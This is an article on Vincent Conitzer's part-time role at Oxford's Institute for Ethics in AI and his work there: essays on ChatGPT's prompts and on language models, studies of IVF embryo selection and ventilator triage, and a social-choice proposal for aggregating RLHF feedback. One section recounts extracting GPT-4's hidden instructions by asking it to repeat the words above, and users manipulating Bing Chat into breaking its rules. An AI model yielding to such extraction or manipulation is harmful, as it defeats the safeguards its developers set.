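# Vincent Conitzer and technical AI engagement at Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI

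## The appointment and its terms

Vincent Conitzer is a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University who works on artificial intelligence, game theory and the mathematics of collective decisions. In February 2021 the University of Oxford announced that he was joining its Institute for Ethics in AI, a research body within the Faculty of Philosophy, as Head of Technical AI Engagement. He held the post part-time alongside his main job in the United States, and the Institute now lists him among its former staff.

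In those years Conitzer also became a prominent advocate of using social choice theory in AI alignment, most visibly in a 2024 position paper. The terms of his Oxford post help determine how much of that work can be credited to Oxford.

AI alignment is the work of making AI systems act according to human intentions and values. This is technically difficult because a system that learns to hit a measurable target may not learn what its designers meant by the target. It is also difficult to decide whose intentions and values count when people disagree.

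Social choice theory is the study of how to combine many people's preferences or judgments into one collective decision. In an election, for example, the same ballots can produce different winners under different counting rules, and theorists try to establish what properties each rule has. Conitzer's branch, computational social choice, also covers questions about algorithms, such as how much computation it takes to find the winner.

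Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a way of training AI systems, especially chatbots, on people's judgments of their outputs. People compare responses, and a second model, called the reward model, learns to predict their judgments and score possible responses. Developers then train the original system to produce high-scoring responses. Because the judgments come from many people who do not always agree, RLHF combines their preferences even when nobody has chosen a rule for doing so.

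### A computer scientist among philosophers

Conitzer was interested in combining preferences long before the Institute existed. His 2006 doctoral dissertation at Carnegie Mellon was titled *Computational Aspects of Preference Aggregation*. Preference aggregation means combining several individuals' rankings or ratings into a collective one. His curriculum vitae from about 2022 lists 49 journal papers and 162 full conference papers. Most of them concern social choice, game theory (the study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide) or mechanism design (the design of rules, such as those for auctions, that lead self-interested participants to a good result). He won the Social Choice and Welfare Prize in 2014 and co-edited the *Handbook of Computational Social Choice* (2016).

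The same list includes a smaller number of papers in philosophy journals, several of them on the Sleeping Beauty problem. In that puzzle, a sleeper wakes once or twice depending on a coin toss, remembers no earlier waking, and has to say how likely it is that the coin landed heads. According to Duke University's *Vincent Conitzer* profile, he was an assistant professor from 2006 and a full professor of computer science and of economics from 2011. He also became a professor of philosophy there in 2015, more than five years before Oxford gave him a philosophy title.

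The Institute he joined was new. Oxford had announced it in June 2019 as part of a £150m gift from Stephen A. Schwarzman, chairman and chief executive of the investment firm Blackstone. It was to belong to the Faculty of Philosophy and be housed in the Stephen A. Schwarzman Centre, a building that would bring Oxford's humanities departments together for the first time. In 2020 the Faculty named a first academic team of "seven philosophers" in *Inaugural academic team appointed to Oxford University's Institute for Ethics in AI*. John Tasioulas, a moral and legal philosopher, came from King's College London as Director. Carissa Véliz and Milo Phillips-Brown became associate professors, Carina Prunkl and Ted Lechterman became postdoctoral fellows, and the other two places went to doctoral students who had yet to start.

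On its page about the new *Institute for Ethics in AI*, the University of Oxford compared the moment to the rise of medical ethics forty years earlier, to which philosophers had made a major contribution. It promised to bring philosophers and other humanities scholars together with "the technical developers and users of AI in academia, business and government". In the Blog of the APA's *Interview with John Tasioulas* (2022), Tasioulas similarly spoke of connecting the humanities to developments in AI and of a dialogue that would benefit both sides. The comparison with medicine suggests why a computer scientist would be useful. An ethicist who advises on a treatment needs to know the alternatives, and someone who objects to a facial recognition system or a voter-profiling tool needs to know what its builders could have done differently.

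Conitzer saw the same gap from the engineers' side. When Carnegie Mellon interviewed him for *Expert in Ethics and AI Joins CMU Faculty This Fall*, he argued that computer science students need ethics in their courses but that it is hard to teach them, because the usual instruction in high-level principles "clashes with the precision computer scientists need for their code". He had tried to supply that precision in some of his earlier research. He, Rachel Freedman and others used people's choices between hypothetical patients to set the priorities by which a kidney exchange algorithm, which matches donors to patients, decides between otherwise equal matchings. A general principle in favour of transparency would also miss a distinction he draws in the Carnegie Mellon article. He thinks an algorithm that sets bail should be interpretable, while one that predicts whether a tumor is malignant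 need not always be.

### What Oxford announced

The University of Oxford announced the appointment on 16 February 2021, the day the Institute launched with an online panel on AI and democracy. Its notice, *AI and Democracy Event Launches Institute for Ethics in AI* (2021), gave Conitzer's titles as Head of Technical AI Engagement at the Institute and Professor of Computer Science and Philosophy. He was still at Duke, where he held a named chair and professorships in three subjects.

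The closest the notice comes to a job description is a remark by Conitzer, who said he hoped to help the Institute "engage directly with technical research and development in AI" and so increase its beneficial impact. He also thought Oxford a good place for making interdisciplinary connections. This could mean acting as a go-between for the philosophers and the people who build AI systems, in companies or in Oxford's computer science department. It could equally mean doing technical research inside the Institute. The University did not say which, and it mentioned no staff, budget, laboratory or teaching that went with the post.

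A second, undated notice does not settle the question. In *Newly appointed Head of Technical AI Engagement joins Oxford University's Institute*, the Faculty of Philosophy welcomed Conitzer as "a member of the research team", which perhaps slightly favours the second reading. The notice does not mention his duties. The rest of it lists his interests: AI where it meets game theory, social choice theory and mechanism design; automated moral decision making; how to think about AI "agents"; and the Sleeping Beauty problem, with its links to the philosophy of mind.

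In its launch notice, the University wrote that Conitzer had lately been working on how people "should collectively decide on the objectives" of AI systems. That description of his work before Oxford nearly summarises the proposal he and his co-authors published three years later. Other people were thinking along these lines too. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) cites a 2020 article, *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence*, and an earlier paper by Conitzer with Walter Sinnott-Armstrong, Jana Schaich Borg and others. So the general idea of settling an AI system's objectives collectively did not begin at the Institute. The announcement is evidence that Conitzer brought the question with him, though Oxford may still have influenced what he did with it.

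### Summers in Oxford

Conitzer described the arrangement most plainly in *Professor Vincent Conitzer*, his page at Pembroke College, one of Oxford's self-governing colleges. He wrote that his main appointment was in the United States and that he had "a part-time (summers) appointment" at the Institute. He was "currently at Duke University, soon at Carnegie Mellon University", which dates the text to shortly before the fall of 2022.

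Pembroke had by then made him a Visiting Fellow. The college's announcement, *Professor Vincent Conitzer elected to Visiting Fellowship*, is undated, but it mentions a paper he gave at a 2021 conference and his coming departure from Duke, so he was elected in 2021 or 2022. The fellowship seems to have followed from the Institute post, since the college introduced him as the Institute's Head of Technical AI Engagement. He had stayed at the college in late August 2019, when he came to examine a doctoral thesis. The college said it looked forward to conversations, events and meetings with students but, like the University, set out no duties.

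Conitzer left Duke for Carnegie Mellon in 2022, keeping an adjunct title at Duke. Carnegie Mellon said at the time that he would continue his part-time appointment at Oxford. At Carnegie Mellon he founded the Foundations of Cooperative AI Lab (FOCAL), which studies how AI systems can cooperate with one another and with people. The lab opened with $3 million from the Center for Emerging Risk Research in Basel and $500,000 from the Cooperative AI Foundation in London. Explaining the lab's purpose to the Future of Life Institute in *Vincent Conitzer*, he said that AI systems that each stubbornly pursue their own objectives could end up with far worse results for everyone than cooperation would produce. He wanted a game theory suited to agents that designers can make fundamentally unlike strategic human beings.

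The Oxford post was much the smaller of the two. Carnegie Mellon gave Conitzer a department and a laboratory with its own funding, while Oxford had him for only part of the year. If the summer arrangement held throughout, and if he left in 2025, the Oxford post amounts to five summers at most. Those "summers" may have included part of term as well as the long vacation, since Oxford Talks' *Professor Vincent Conitzer* page lists him as the host of a seminar on 18 May 2023, in the middle of Trinity Term, the last term of Oxford's academic year. He held the Oxford title all year, wherever he was working, so it is risky to treat a paper as Oxford work just because the title appears under his name.

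### When the post began and ended

Sources disagree on the dates of Conitzer's appointment. The Institute lists him among its former academic staff in *Institute alumni* as "Professor of Computer Science, 2020 - 2025". The careers website AcademicJobs lists him at Oxford from 2021 to 2026 but gives no source.

February 2021 is the best date available for the start of the appointment, because the University announced then that Conitzer "is joining". The Institute's date of "2020" may refer to the academic year 2020–21, which began in October 2020, since the Institute arranges its alumni by academic year. Alternatively, the Institute may have agreed the appointment in 2020 and kept the news for the launch. By the day of the announcement, it already counted a Head of Technical AI Engagement among the appointments it had made.

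The end date of the appointment is harder to establish. Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy still listed Conitzer in its directory with both titles in April 2024. The alumni listing groups him with visiting fellows from autumn 2025 and summer 2026 and a doctoral student who finished in 2026, so the Institute evidently regards him as having left in the 2025–26 academic year. A departure in autumn 2025 would fit both that grouping and the year in his entry, whereas the 2026 date given by AcademicJobs would fit only the grouping.

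However, Carnegie Mellon's biography of Conitzer still called him Head of Technical AI Engagement in May 2026, and so did a profile by FAR.AI, an AI safety research nonprofit, in July 2026. Neither is strong evidence that he still held the post. Several entries in the Carnegie Mellon biography are dated 10 October 2025, including entries for talks he gave in 2024, so the page was probably last updated then, and the Oxford title may well have been correct on that day. The FAR.AI profile contains little besides his name and the title. An employer's own list of former staff is better evidence than biographies on other organisations' websites, so most likely the post ended in 2025 and the biographies went out of date.

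The alumni entry gives Conitzer's professorship, without "and Philosophy" in the title, but not his position as Head of Technical AI Engagement. It therefore does not show whether he gave up both positions at once or stopped being Head earlier. No dated statement from him or the Institute about his leaving has come to light.

By August 2026, Edward Harcourt, a philosopher at Keble College, had taken over as Director, initially for 12 months, according to the Institute for Ethics in AI's *Professor Edward Harcourt MBE appointed Director of the Institute*. The Institute for Ethics in AI's *Institute team* did not list Conitzer or anyone with his former title at that time. The senior managers did include a computer scientist, Sir Nigel Shadbolt, as Distinguished Senior Scientist and Head of Human Centred AI.

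The Institute has not described Shadbolt as Conitzer's successor. Shadbolt was involved with the Institute before Conitzer was. In February 2021 he chaired its Steering Group and sat on the panel at its launch, on the day the University announced Conitzer's appointment. His title also names a field of research, human-centred AI, whereas Conitzer's named an activity, technical AI engagement. The Institute by then had technical people of its own, with three doctoral students in computer science among its graduate scholars, one of whom Shadbolt was helping to supervise.

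## Seminar, essays and joint research at Oxford

Conitzer wrote on his Pembroke College page that AI was already changing how society functions and would soon change it more. For the future to go well, he argued, researchers had to pursue "beneficial outcomes" as well as greater capabilities, which "requires engagement with many other disciplines". He did not explain why computer scientists could not identify these outcomes on their own. His research with ethicists suggests one reason: a programmer can measure how often a system predicts correctly, but that does not settle whether a hospital may act on the prediction or whose values should guide it.

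The public record of this work at Oxford is small. Conitzer chaired one colloquium, wrote two essays for the Institute's blog and published several papers with Oxford ethicists, most of whom worked at a different centre.

### The colloquium of May 2023

On 18 May 2023 Conitzer chaired an online colloquium, "AI Systems, Impacts, and Accountability". The main speaker was Gretchen Krueger, a policy researcher at OpenAI. *Ethics in AI Colloquium*, an events page from TORCH, Oxford's humanities research centre, lists three commentators: Elizabeth Renieris, a privacy lawyer and senior research associate at the Institute; Carina Prunkl, a postdoctoral philosopher at the Institute; and Michael Cheng, a doctoral student in AI engineering at Magdalen College.

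According to the abstract, AI could cut the cost of healthcare and law, widen access to learning and help with climate change and pandemics, but these benefits should not be expected by default. Without proper governance, increasingly advanced systems would enable severe harms. The proposed remedy was accountability through audits, outside scrutiny and regulation. The abstract does not specify who would do the auditing or how much access a company would have to give them, and both matter a good deal. The *Ethics in AI Colloquium* page of Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy linked to a YouTube livestream, but no written account of the discussion appears to exist.

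The evening fits the reading of Conitzer's job as a go-between, since he brought someone from a leading AI company together with a lawyer, a philosopher and an engineer. It is also the only event that Oxford Talks lists him as hosting. The Faculty of Philosophy's list of Institute events, which runs to the end of 2025, does not include him as a speaker, though it does include technical speakers such as Stuart Russell of Berkeley, who spoke on "provably beneficial" AI. But most of the events took place between October and March, when a summer appointee would usually have been in the United States, and the list seldom includes the chair's name.

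AI and Faith's *Conference Report from AI, Ethics and Society* describes a three-day academic conference at Keble College, Oxford, in August 2022. Conitzer sat on the steering committee of that conference series, according to AIES's *Steering Committee* page for 2023. There is no record of whether he helped bring the conference to Oxford.

### The instructions behind ChatGPT

The Institute for Ethics in AI's *AI Ethics at Oxford Blog* lists two posts by Conitzer, both from 2024. He wrote the first, *How ChatGPT has been prompted to respect safety, fairness, and copyright*, with Derek Leben, an ethicist at Carnegie Mellon's Tepper School of Business. The school republished the post under the same date, 26 February, and credited the Institute.

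Conitzer and Leben began with a problem that every chatbot developer faces. A model that learns from vast amounts of text can learn to produce hate speech or directions for committing a crime. Developers can train it further to prevent this. They can also use a much simpler method and place instructions in ordinary English ahead of the user's conversation. Users do not normally see these instructions, but some have gotten chatbots to reveal them.

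In early 2023, users extracted the instructions for Microsoft's Bing Chat, internally named Sydney. Microsoft wanted the chatbot's answers to be informative, positive and engaging, and to avoid being "vague, controversial, or off-topic". Bing Chat still produced offensive replies, and some users manipulated it into breaking the rules. Conitzer and Leben nevertheless found it remarkable how well such plain instructions worked across so many situations.

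Leben tried the same thing on GPT-4 in December 2023 by asking it to repeat all the words above his message. The reply included rules for DALL·E, OpenAI's image generator. Whenever a picture contained people, the model had to specify a descent and a gender for each of them. It had to use all descents with equal probability, and it could not make everyone in an occupation the same gender or race. A month later Conitzer found that OpenAI had dropped the rule. He asked for pictures of basketball players and of scientists, and according to the essay, the change had "obvious effects" on the results. A chatbot may repeat its instructions inaccurately, but the change in the pictures is some evidence that the rule was real.

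The authors did not know why OpenAI removed it. They used the example of American doctors to show what the company had to decide. Black Americans make up about 14% of the population and 6% of doctors. If someone asks for 100 pictures of doctors, a developer could aim for any of these results:

| Policy | Black doctors per 100 images |
|---|---|
| Give each of five census racial groups an equal chance | 20 |
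| Match the whole population | 14 |
| Match the actual profession | 6 |
| Do nothing | Unclear, perhaps fewer than 6 |

Doing nothing can produce a figure below 6% because the training images may underrepresent Black doctors even more than the profession does. Conitzer and Leben thought the best candidates were matching the profession, which shows the world as it is, and matching the population, which shows it as it ideally ought to be. They acknowledged that someone could defend the 20% figure as compensation for past unfairness. The categories are also open to dispute. The US census counts people of Middle Eastern descent as white, which many have objected to for years, whereas OpenAI's rule gave them their own category. That rule named six descents as examples, and equal chances would give each about 17%.

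By 15 February 2024 the instructions concerned copyright more than fairness. The model was not allowed to imitate any artist whose latest work was made after 1912. If a user asked for such an artist, the model had to replace the name with three adjectives describing the style, and add an artistic movement and the medium. It could draw someone with a public figure's gender and build, but not the figure's likeness. Conitzer and Leben inferred that OpenAI mainly wanted to avoid legal trouble.

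They concluded in favour of instructions of this kind, largely because people can read them. They considered the opposite view, that a company should leave the bias in its data on display, but objected that some output, such as a detailed plan for a crime, is unacceptable from any system. Publishing the instructions lets outsiders find faults. It also lets companies show one another that they are taking precautions, which makes a race to drop those precautions less likely. They made an exception for rules whose publication would help people get around them.

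The weak point is how open these instructions were. OpenAI had not published them, and Leben had to extract them with a trick. One of the copyright rules even forbade the model to discuss copyright policies with users. The authors replied that OpenAI did not seem to have tried very hard to hide the text, which is true but a low standard. Companies have since gone further voluntarily. In March 2026 the Institute's blog carried a post on the new constitution for Claude, a document in which the AI company Anthropic sets out how its model should behave. Readers can now use a published text to start the kind of public discussion Conitzer and Leben wanted, although the text cannot show whether the model complies with it.

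### What language models suggest about people

Conitzer's second co-author on the blog was Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and a pioneer of deep learning, the technique behind current language models. Their post *What do Large Language Models tell us about ourselves?* (July 2024) proposes measuring human intelligence against AI, where researchers usually do the reverse, because people often know more about how an AI system works than about how the brain works.

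Their model for this was Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, essentially by searching efficiently through a huge number of possible moves. People learned that search is enough to play superb chess. They also learned that chess is a poor measure of intelligence in general, because the same method is useless for picking out the people in a photograph of a crowd, which humans find easy.

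Bengio and Conitzer applied the same reasoning to language. Language models are enormous and hard to interpret, but the techniques for making them are simple enough for a university student to learn. If these techniques can produce fluent, coherent text on almost any subject, then producing such text requires nothing more complicated. This is harder to dismiss than the lesson about chess because people tend to identify with their inner monologue, and much of that monologue may come from a process of prediction that no inner "I" controls.

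Bengio and Conitzer took seriously the objection that chess and language are not comparable. Deep Blue mostly worked out its moves for itself, whereas language models learn from a vast amount of human writing and may only be parroting it. They conceded that models were too quick to match a question to something familiar, and that none had yet written anything strikingly original. But they replied that most of what people say is unoriginal too, and that people also give stock answers to questions they have not listened to closely. They added that models could write sensibly on subjects that were surely absent from their training data. Because this is difficult to prove, they suggested a test in which topics are drawn at random from a set far larger than the training data, so that a model is very unlikely to have seen the one it gets.

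One of those concessions is now out of date. In 2024 the authors could write that nobody checked the morning news for a language model's latest insight. AI systems have since solved open problems in mathematics, which removes the best evidence for the parroting objection. The authors asked whether larger versions of the 2024 models would get that far or whether some further ingredient was necessary. The newer successes do not clearly settle this, because developers have changed their training methods as well as the size of the models.

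The inference about human beings is less secure than the one about machines. Bengio and Conitzer acknowledged that although a simple process can produce language, people may not produce it that way. Deep Blue, their own example, searched far more positions than any grandmaster, so grandmasters must do something else to keep up. Language models likewise learn from far more text than anyone could read. Bengio and Conitzer answered that the difference may be one of degree, since chess players do search a little and speakers do reuse what they have heard. That supports their modest conclusion that more of human speech and reasoning is automatic than people like to think, but it does not show that all of it is.

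Bengio and Conitzer disagreed about consciousness in a footnote. Bengio held that computational models of consciousness had removed the mystery from subjective experience, and that scientific theories could already help to assess whether a machine is conscious. Conitzer welcomed that research but did not think it had made the hard problems much less mysterious. He suspected that some were partly metaphysical, and he was wary of strong claims in either direction. He and Walter Sinnott-Armstrong, a philosopher at Duke, had written a chapter on a related question, "How Much Moral Status Could AI Ever Achieve?" A being has moral status if its interests matter for its own sake. Conitzer's curriculum vitae lists the chapter in *Rethinking Moral Status*, a volume whose editors included Julian Savulescu and Hazem Zohny of Oxford.

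### Choosing embryos in IVF

Savulescu, a moral philosopher, was also Conitzer's main Oxford collaborator on medical AI. In IVF, a clinic fertilises several eggs, grows the embryos for a few days and chooses one to transfer. Embryologists have traditionally graded embryos by their appearance under a microscope. Newer software scores them from images or time-lapse video, and most of it is a "black box", meaning people can see the images and the score but cannot follow how the software calculates one from the other.

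In *Ethical Implementation of Artificial Intelligence to Select Embryos in In Vitro Fertilization* (2021), Afnan, Rudin and colleagues, including Conitzer and Savulescu, opposed putting such software into clinics at that stage. The same group published a companion paper in a medical journal, *Interpretable, not black-box, artificial intelligence should be used for embryo selection*.

Part of their case was scientific. Nobody had published a randomised trial of the software. Existing studies showed that it could tell good embryos from poor ones, but clinics usually have to choose between embryos of similar quality. Failures are also harder to notice in a black box. If the score depends on a quirk of one clinic's images, the software may do badly with other patients, and no one can see that dependence in the calculation.

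The remaining concerns were ethical. A score might favour embryos of one sex, or embryos with a disease trait associated with a better chance of pregnancy. Parents who see only a number cannot object to a trade-off they do not know about, and their doctor cannot explain it. The score in effect replaces their own value judgment. It is also unclear who is responsible if the choice turns out badly.

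The authors proposed using an interpretable model instead, simple enough for a person to follow how the embryo's features lead to its score. An embryologist could then check the reasoning and overrule it. They also wanted randomised trials before clinical use, and long-term follow-up of the children. In 2022 they called for an open repository of embryo data so that outsiders could build and test models too.

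*Ethics of artificial intelligence in embryo assessment* (Koplin, Johnston and colleagues, 2024) sets out two objections to demands of this kind. One is that the demands hold machines to a higher standard than embryologists, who cannot fully explain their own judgments either. The other comes from the philosopher Alex John London, who argues that accuracy matters more than explanation. Doctors, for example, prescribe lithium as a mood stabiliser without knowing how it works. London calls a blanket preference for transparency a "lethal prejudice", because insisting on a transparent model harms patients if an opaque one would give them better results.

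London's is the more serious objection, and Conitzer accepts something like it elsewhere, since he does not think software that detects tumours must always be interpretable. The difference may be that a tumour is either malignant or not, whereas the best embryo depends partly on what the parents want. The other reply is that interpretability may not reduce accuracy. Cynthia Rudin, the Duke computer scientist and second author of the 2021 paper, has long argued that interpretable models need not perform worse. *A brief history of artificial intelligence embryo selection* (2023) reports emerging evidence that black-box models are worse at selecting embryos than more interpretable ones. Yanhe Liu, one of its authors, had also worked on the 2021 papers, so it is not an independent assessment.

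The trials that the group asked for have begun to appear. In *Deep learning versus manual morphology-based embryo selection in IVF*, Illingworth, Venetis and colleagues (2024) randomised 1,066 women at 14 clinics in Australia and Europe. A deep-learning program called iDAScore chose the embryo for half of them, and embryologists using standard grading chose it for the rest. The pregnancy rates were 46.5% with the program and 48.2% with standard grading. The researchers wanted to show that the program was at most five percentage points worse, but they could not, because the data were compatible with a deficit of up to 7.7 points. The Health Research Authority's *Evaluating iDA on day 5* reports live birth rates of 39.8% with the program and 43.5% without it, a difference that could be due to chance in a trial of this size. The program took 21 seconds, compared with 208 for standard grading.

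A second trial, with 442 patients and a different program, did meet its target. *Implementation readiness of artificial intelligence in in vitro fertilization* (Chang, 2026) concludes from the two trials that clinics should judge each product separately and use it to assist embryologists, not to replace them. In September 2025, American regulators cleared a machine-learning tool for embryo assessment for the first time. *Automation in the IVF laboratory in 2026* points out that a patient who has her frozen embryos transferred one at a time eventually receives every viable one. Better ranking can therefore bring a pregnancy forward but cannot change the total number of births.

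These results support the group's warning that clinical use in 2021 was premature. They provide less evidence about interpretability, because both trials compared software with embryologists, not black-box models with interpretable ones.

### Who should get the ventilator

Conitzer's other project with Oxford ethicists was about which of two patients should get the only ventilator, a decision that doctors feared having to make early in the COVID-19 pandemic. Chan, Schaich Borg and colleagues (2022) put the question to the British public in *Which features of patients are morally relevant in ventilator triage?* and compared the answers with the British Medical Association's guidance. The guidance aimed at the greatest medical benefit for the greatest number and ruled out age in itself as a criterion.

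In June 2020 the researchers asked 525 UK residents to name, in their own words, features of a patient that doctors should consider and features that it would be wrong to consider. Participants most often named age as relevant (81% of responses), followed by general health (73%) and prospect of recovery (72%). They most often ruled out race (56%), gender (45%) and economic status (41%).

A second group of 505 people rated 30 of these features in November and December 2020. The scale ran from −3, for a feature that should count strongly against a patient, to +3, for one that should count strongly in the patient's favour. These are some of the average ratings:

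| The patient… | Average |
|---|---|
| will die very soon without a ventilator | 2.02 |
| is pregnant | 1.98 |
| has waited a long time | 1.66 |
| is a health worker infected while treating COVID-19 patients | 1.44 |
| has several dependents | 1.06 |
| is older than the other patient | 0.47 |
| has a lower chance of surviving even with treatment | −0.21 |
| caught the virus through needless risks | −0.41 |
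| has committed a violent crime | −0.65 |

The public broadly shared the guidance's concern with medical need and opposition to discrimination, but it also cared about factors the guidance left out. Some 57% wanted dependents to count in a patient's favour, and 46% wanted a violent crime to count against. Most people in the first survey mentioned age, usually for medical reasons such as life expectancy. But when people in the second survey considered age by itself, only 21% thought that being older should count against a patient.

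A low chance of survival scored close to zero on average, but 51% of people counted it against the patient and 28% counted it in the patient's favour. Chan and colleagues suggest that the first group wanted to save as many lives as possible and the second wanted to help whoever was worst off. The result was not statistically significant under the threshold they used, which was stricter than usual because they were testing 30 features at once.

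Even if many people want to penalise criminals, that does not make it right to do so, and the authors agree that nobody should draw moral conclusions directly from a survey. They argue that the results should still matter to doctors because publicly funded hospitals should be responsive to the community's values, and because patients may lose trust in doctors whose rules they find alien. The authors therefore give public opinion some weight, but they don't say how much, or what to do when the public is prejudiced. They also accept that participants might have answered differently if they had discussed the issues and heard the arguments on each side.

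Conitzer listed the Institute as one of his affiliations on these papers. Savulescu and Dominic Wilkinson, a doctor and ethicist who worked on the triage survey, belonged to the Oxford Uehiro Centre for Practical Ethics, a separate body in the same Faculty of Philosophy. The survey's other authors were at Uehiro or Duke, and none of Conitzer's co-authors on the embryo papers or the two blog essays came from the Institute.

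The dates also weaken any claim that the Institute brought these people together. The researchers had finished both triage surveys before Oxford announced Conitzer's appointment, and the first embryo paper appeared only three months after the announcement. Sinnott-Armstrong, Conitzer's longtime colleague at Duke, was already working with the Oxford group. *Which factors should be included in triage?* (Wilkinson, Zohny and colleagues, 2020) reported an earlier British survey, and its authors included Savulescu and Sinnott-Armstrong but not Conitzer.

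The triage survey also belongs to a longer project of Conitzer's with Sinnott-Armstrong and Jana Schaich Borg, another Duke researcher. The three wrote a book for general readers, *Moral AI* (2024), and the bookseller U Culture's listing for it gives both Conitzer's Oxford and Carnegie Mellon titles. In slides for a talk on the book, Conitzer outlined their method for building moral judgment into a machine. Researchers first ask ordinary people which features of a situation matter morally, then refine the list and confirm it with other people, much as the two ventilator surveys did. Next they present cases in which the features conflict, correct the answers for bias, ignorance and inconsistency, and build a model of each person's judgment. The last step is to combine the individual models into a judgment for the group, which requires a rule from social choice theory.

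## The proposal to combine human feedback by social choice

Conitzer, Freedman and ten colleagues (2024) argued for openly choosing a rule to combine human feedback in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, a position paper about chatbots and similar systems. They started from a weakness of RLHF. The usual method assumes that all raters share one true scale of quality and depart from it only by random error. If half of them want a chatbot to take sides on a political question and half want it to stay neutral, the method treats the disagreement as noise and gives each response a single score, so the training procedure produces a compromise that nobody has to defend.

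Conitzer and colleagues wanted developers to pick the rule deliberately, using what social choice theorists have learned about the faults of different rules. They expected this to produce fairer systems that more people would accept, and better answers on matters of fact, since a varied group is less likely to overlook something important. Replacing the ratings with a written list of principles does not remove the problem, because someone still has to decide whose principles go on the list. The paper sketched several methods but reported no experiments, and it left many questions to later research, including who should give feedback and in what form.

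### One set of ballots, three winners

Their main example has 23 voters ranking three options. The options could be three answers to the same question.

| Voters | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | A | B | C |
| 4 | A | C | B |
| 9 | B | C | A |
| 4 | C | A | B |
| 2 | C | B | A |

The Borda count gives an option two points for each first place and one for each second place. A gets 20 points, B gets 24 and C gets 25, so C wins.

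Instant runoff eliminates the option with the fewest first-place votes, which is C with six. Four of C's supporters then move to A and two to B, so A wins by 12 to 11.

Ranked pairs compares the options two at a time. A beats B by 12 to 11, B beats C by 13 to 10, and C beats A by 15 to 8. These majorities form a cycle, although each voter's ranking is consistent. The rule breaks the cycle by ignoring the narrowest victory, A's over B, which leaves B in first place.

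No rule avoids every difficulty of this kind. In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow considered rules that turn any set of individual rankings of three or more options into one consistent group ranking. He added two modest-sounding conditions. If everybody prefers A to B, the group ranking must put A above B, and the group's order of A and B must depend only on how individuals order those two. Arrow proved that only dictatorships, in which one person's preferences always prevail, meet all these requirements.

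Theorists usually respond by relaxing the last condition, as the Borda count does. In one example, A beats B by 12 to 11 when they are the only options. When C is added, B finishes ahead of A by 24 points to 20, though no voter has changed their mind about A and B. Rules that use ratings can avoid the theorem, but they have to assume that one person's 7 means the same as another's.

*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* includes a proof that, in ordinary RLHF, a reward model with unlimited data and complete freedom in how it scores each response ranks responses by their Borda scores. With these 23 voters, it would rank C first. But many developers first replace each split among raters with the majority's verdict to remove noise. The training then follows Copeland's rule, which counts how many head-to-head contests an option wins. Here each option wins one, so all three tie.

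### Where a chosen rule would go

Conitzer and colleagues called their main proposal reinforcement learning from collective human feedback (RLCHF). Its two versions apply the social choice rule at different stages of training.

The jury version asks several people, instead of one, to rank the same responses to a prompt, and combines their rankings before the reward model sees them:

R = F(R₁, …, Rₙ)

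Here R₁ to Rₙ are the jurors' rankings, F is the voting rule and R is the collective ranking. The rest of the training stays the same. An outsider with the ballots could check R by recomputing it, which is this version's main attraction.

The obvious drawback is the cost of asking several people about each prompt. Developers often collect detailed ratings, reduce them to two or three categories and in effect average the result. *Granular feedback merits sophisticated aggregation* (2025) suggests that when the original ratings are detailed enough, more sophisticated ways of combining them can match the quality of that average at lower cost.

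The other version applies the rule after a model has learned to predict individual ratings. This model, written ψ, estimates how a person with features f would rate response y to prompt x. Developers then draw up N sets of features that represent the people the system will affect, and combine the predictions:

r(x, y) = W(ψ(x, f₁, y), …, ψ(x, f_N, y))

W is a welfare function, a rule that turns many ratings into one, and r is the reward used in training. Suppose three people would rate one response 9, 9 and 0, and another 5, 5 and 5. If W is the average, the first response wins 6 to 5. If W is the lowest rating, the second wins 5 to 0. Developers have to specify W to use the formula, so they must state which rule they prefer.

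This version could also correct for an unrepresentative pool of raters, because developers choose the N sets of features separately. But its voters are simulated, and the authors expected the predictions to work only for people, prompts and responses like those in the training data. A model given little more than someone's age and nationality might also assign them the typical opinion of their group.

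The paper's most radical suggestion was to hold a simulated election each time a user enters a prompt. The system would generate many candidate responses, predict how a representative set of people would rate each one, and return the winner. With 10 candidates and 100 simulated people, every answer would require 1,000 predicted ratings. Developers could then drop fine-tuning altogether and change the voting rule without retraining the model. The rule could also pick several winners, to be presented as a list of typical answers. A variant that needs less computation per answer holds the simulated elections in advance and trains the system to imitate the winning responses.

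### Clones, unanimity and average satisfaction

The position paper identified properties that matter more for chatbots than for ordinary elections, but it did not recommend a particular rule. One of these properties is independence of clones. Suppose 52% of a group prefer a Chinese restaurant and 48% an Indian one. Someone then lists the Chinese restaurant's two floors as separate options, and its supporters divide evenly, 26% for each. Under plurality voting, where the option with the most first places wins, the Indian restaurant now wins with 48%.

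Clones are rare among restaurants, but a language model asked the same question ten times may give nearly the same answer eight times. Clones also distort the Borda count, but they help the side that has them instead of hurting it. Suppose the Indian restaurant is the one with two floors, and everyone slightly prefers the ground floor. With 100 voters, the Chinese restaurant gets two points from each of its 52 supporters, for a total of 104. The Indian ground floor gets two points from each of its 48 supporters and one from each of the other 52, so it wins with 148.

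Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, took up this part of the agenda. They proved that standard reward learning is sensitive to near-copies of responses and designed a version that is not. Their version weights each response by how much of the space of possible responses lies closer to it than to any other response in the data, so near-copies share a weight.

The researchers tried both methods on the prompt "Describe Paris", using a language model to write the descriptions and to play three types of rater, who cared to different degrees about food, art and romance. With the standard method, romance earned the highest reward until they added near-copies, and then art overtook it. The rewards hardly changed with the weighted method. The test shows that the problem can occur, but they did not measure how often it does. Someone also has to decide when two responses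 count as close, and that choice affects the weights.

Reward models can also fail a more basic requirement, which is to respect unanimous preferences. In *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024) studied reward models that score a response by a weighted sum of its features. They proved that standard training can rank response B above response A even when every rater prefers A. The same weights apply to every comparison, and the weights that best fit all the others may get this one backwards. The Borda count never makes this mistake, so the failure comes from restricting the reward model to a weighted sum.

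Taking majority verdicts first does not help, because Ge and colleagues showed that in the same setting every rule based only on majority verdicts can violate unanimity. They constructed a rule that respects unanimity and follows the majority's ranking whenever that ranking is consistent and the model can represent it. Like most results of this type, theirs proves that bad cases exist but not how common they are.

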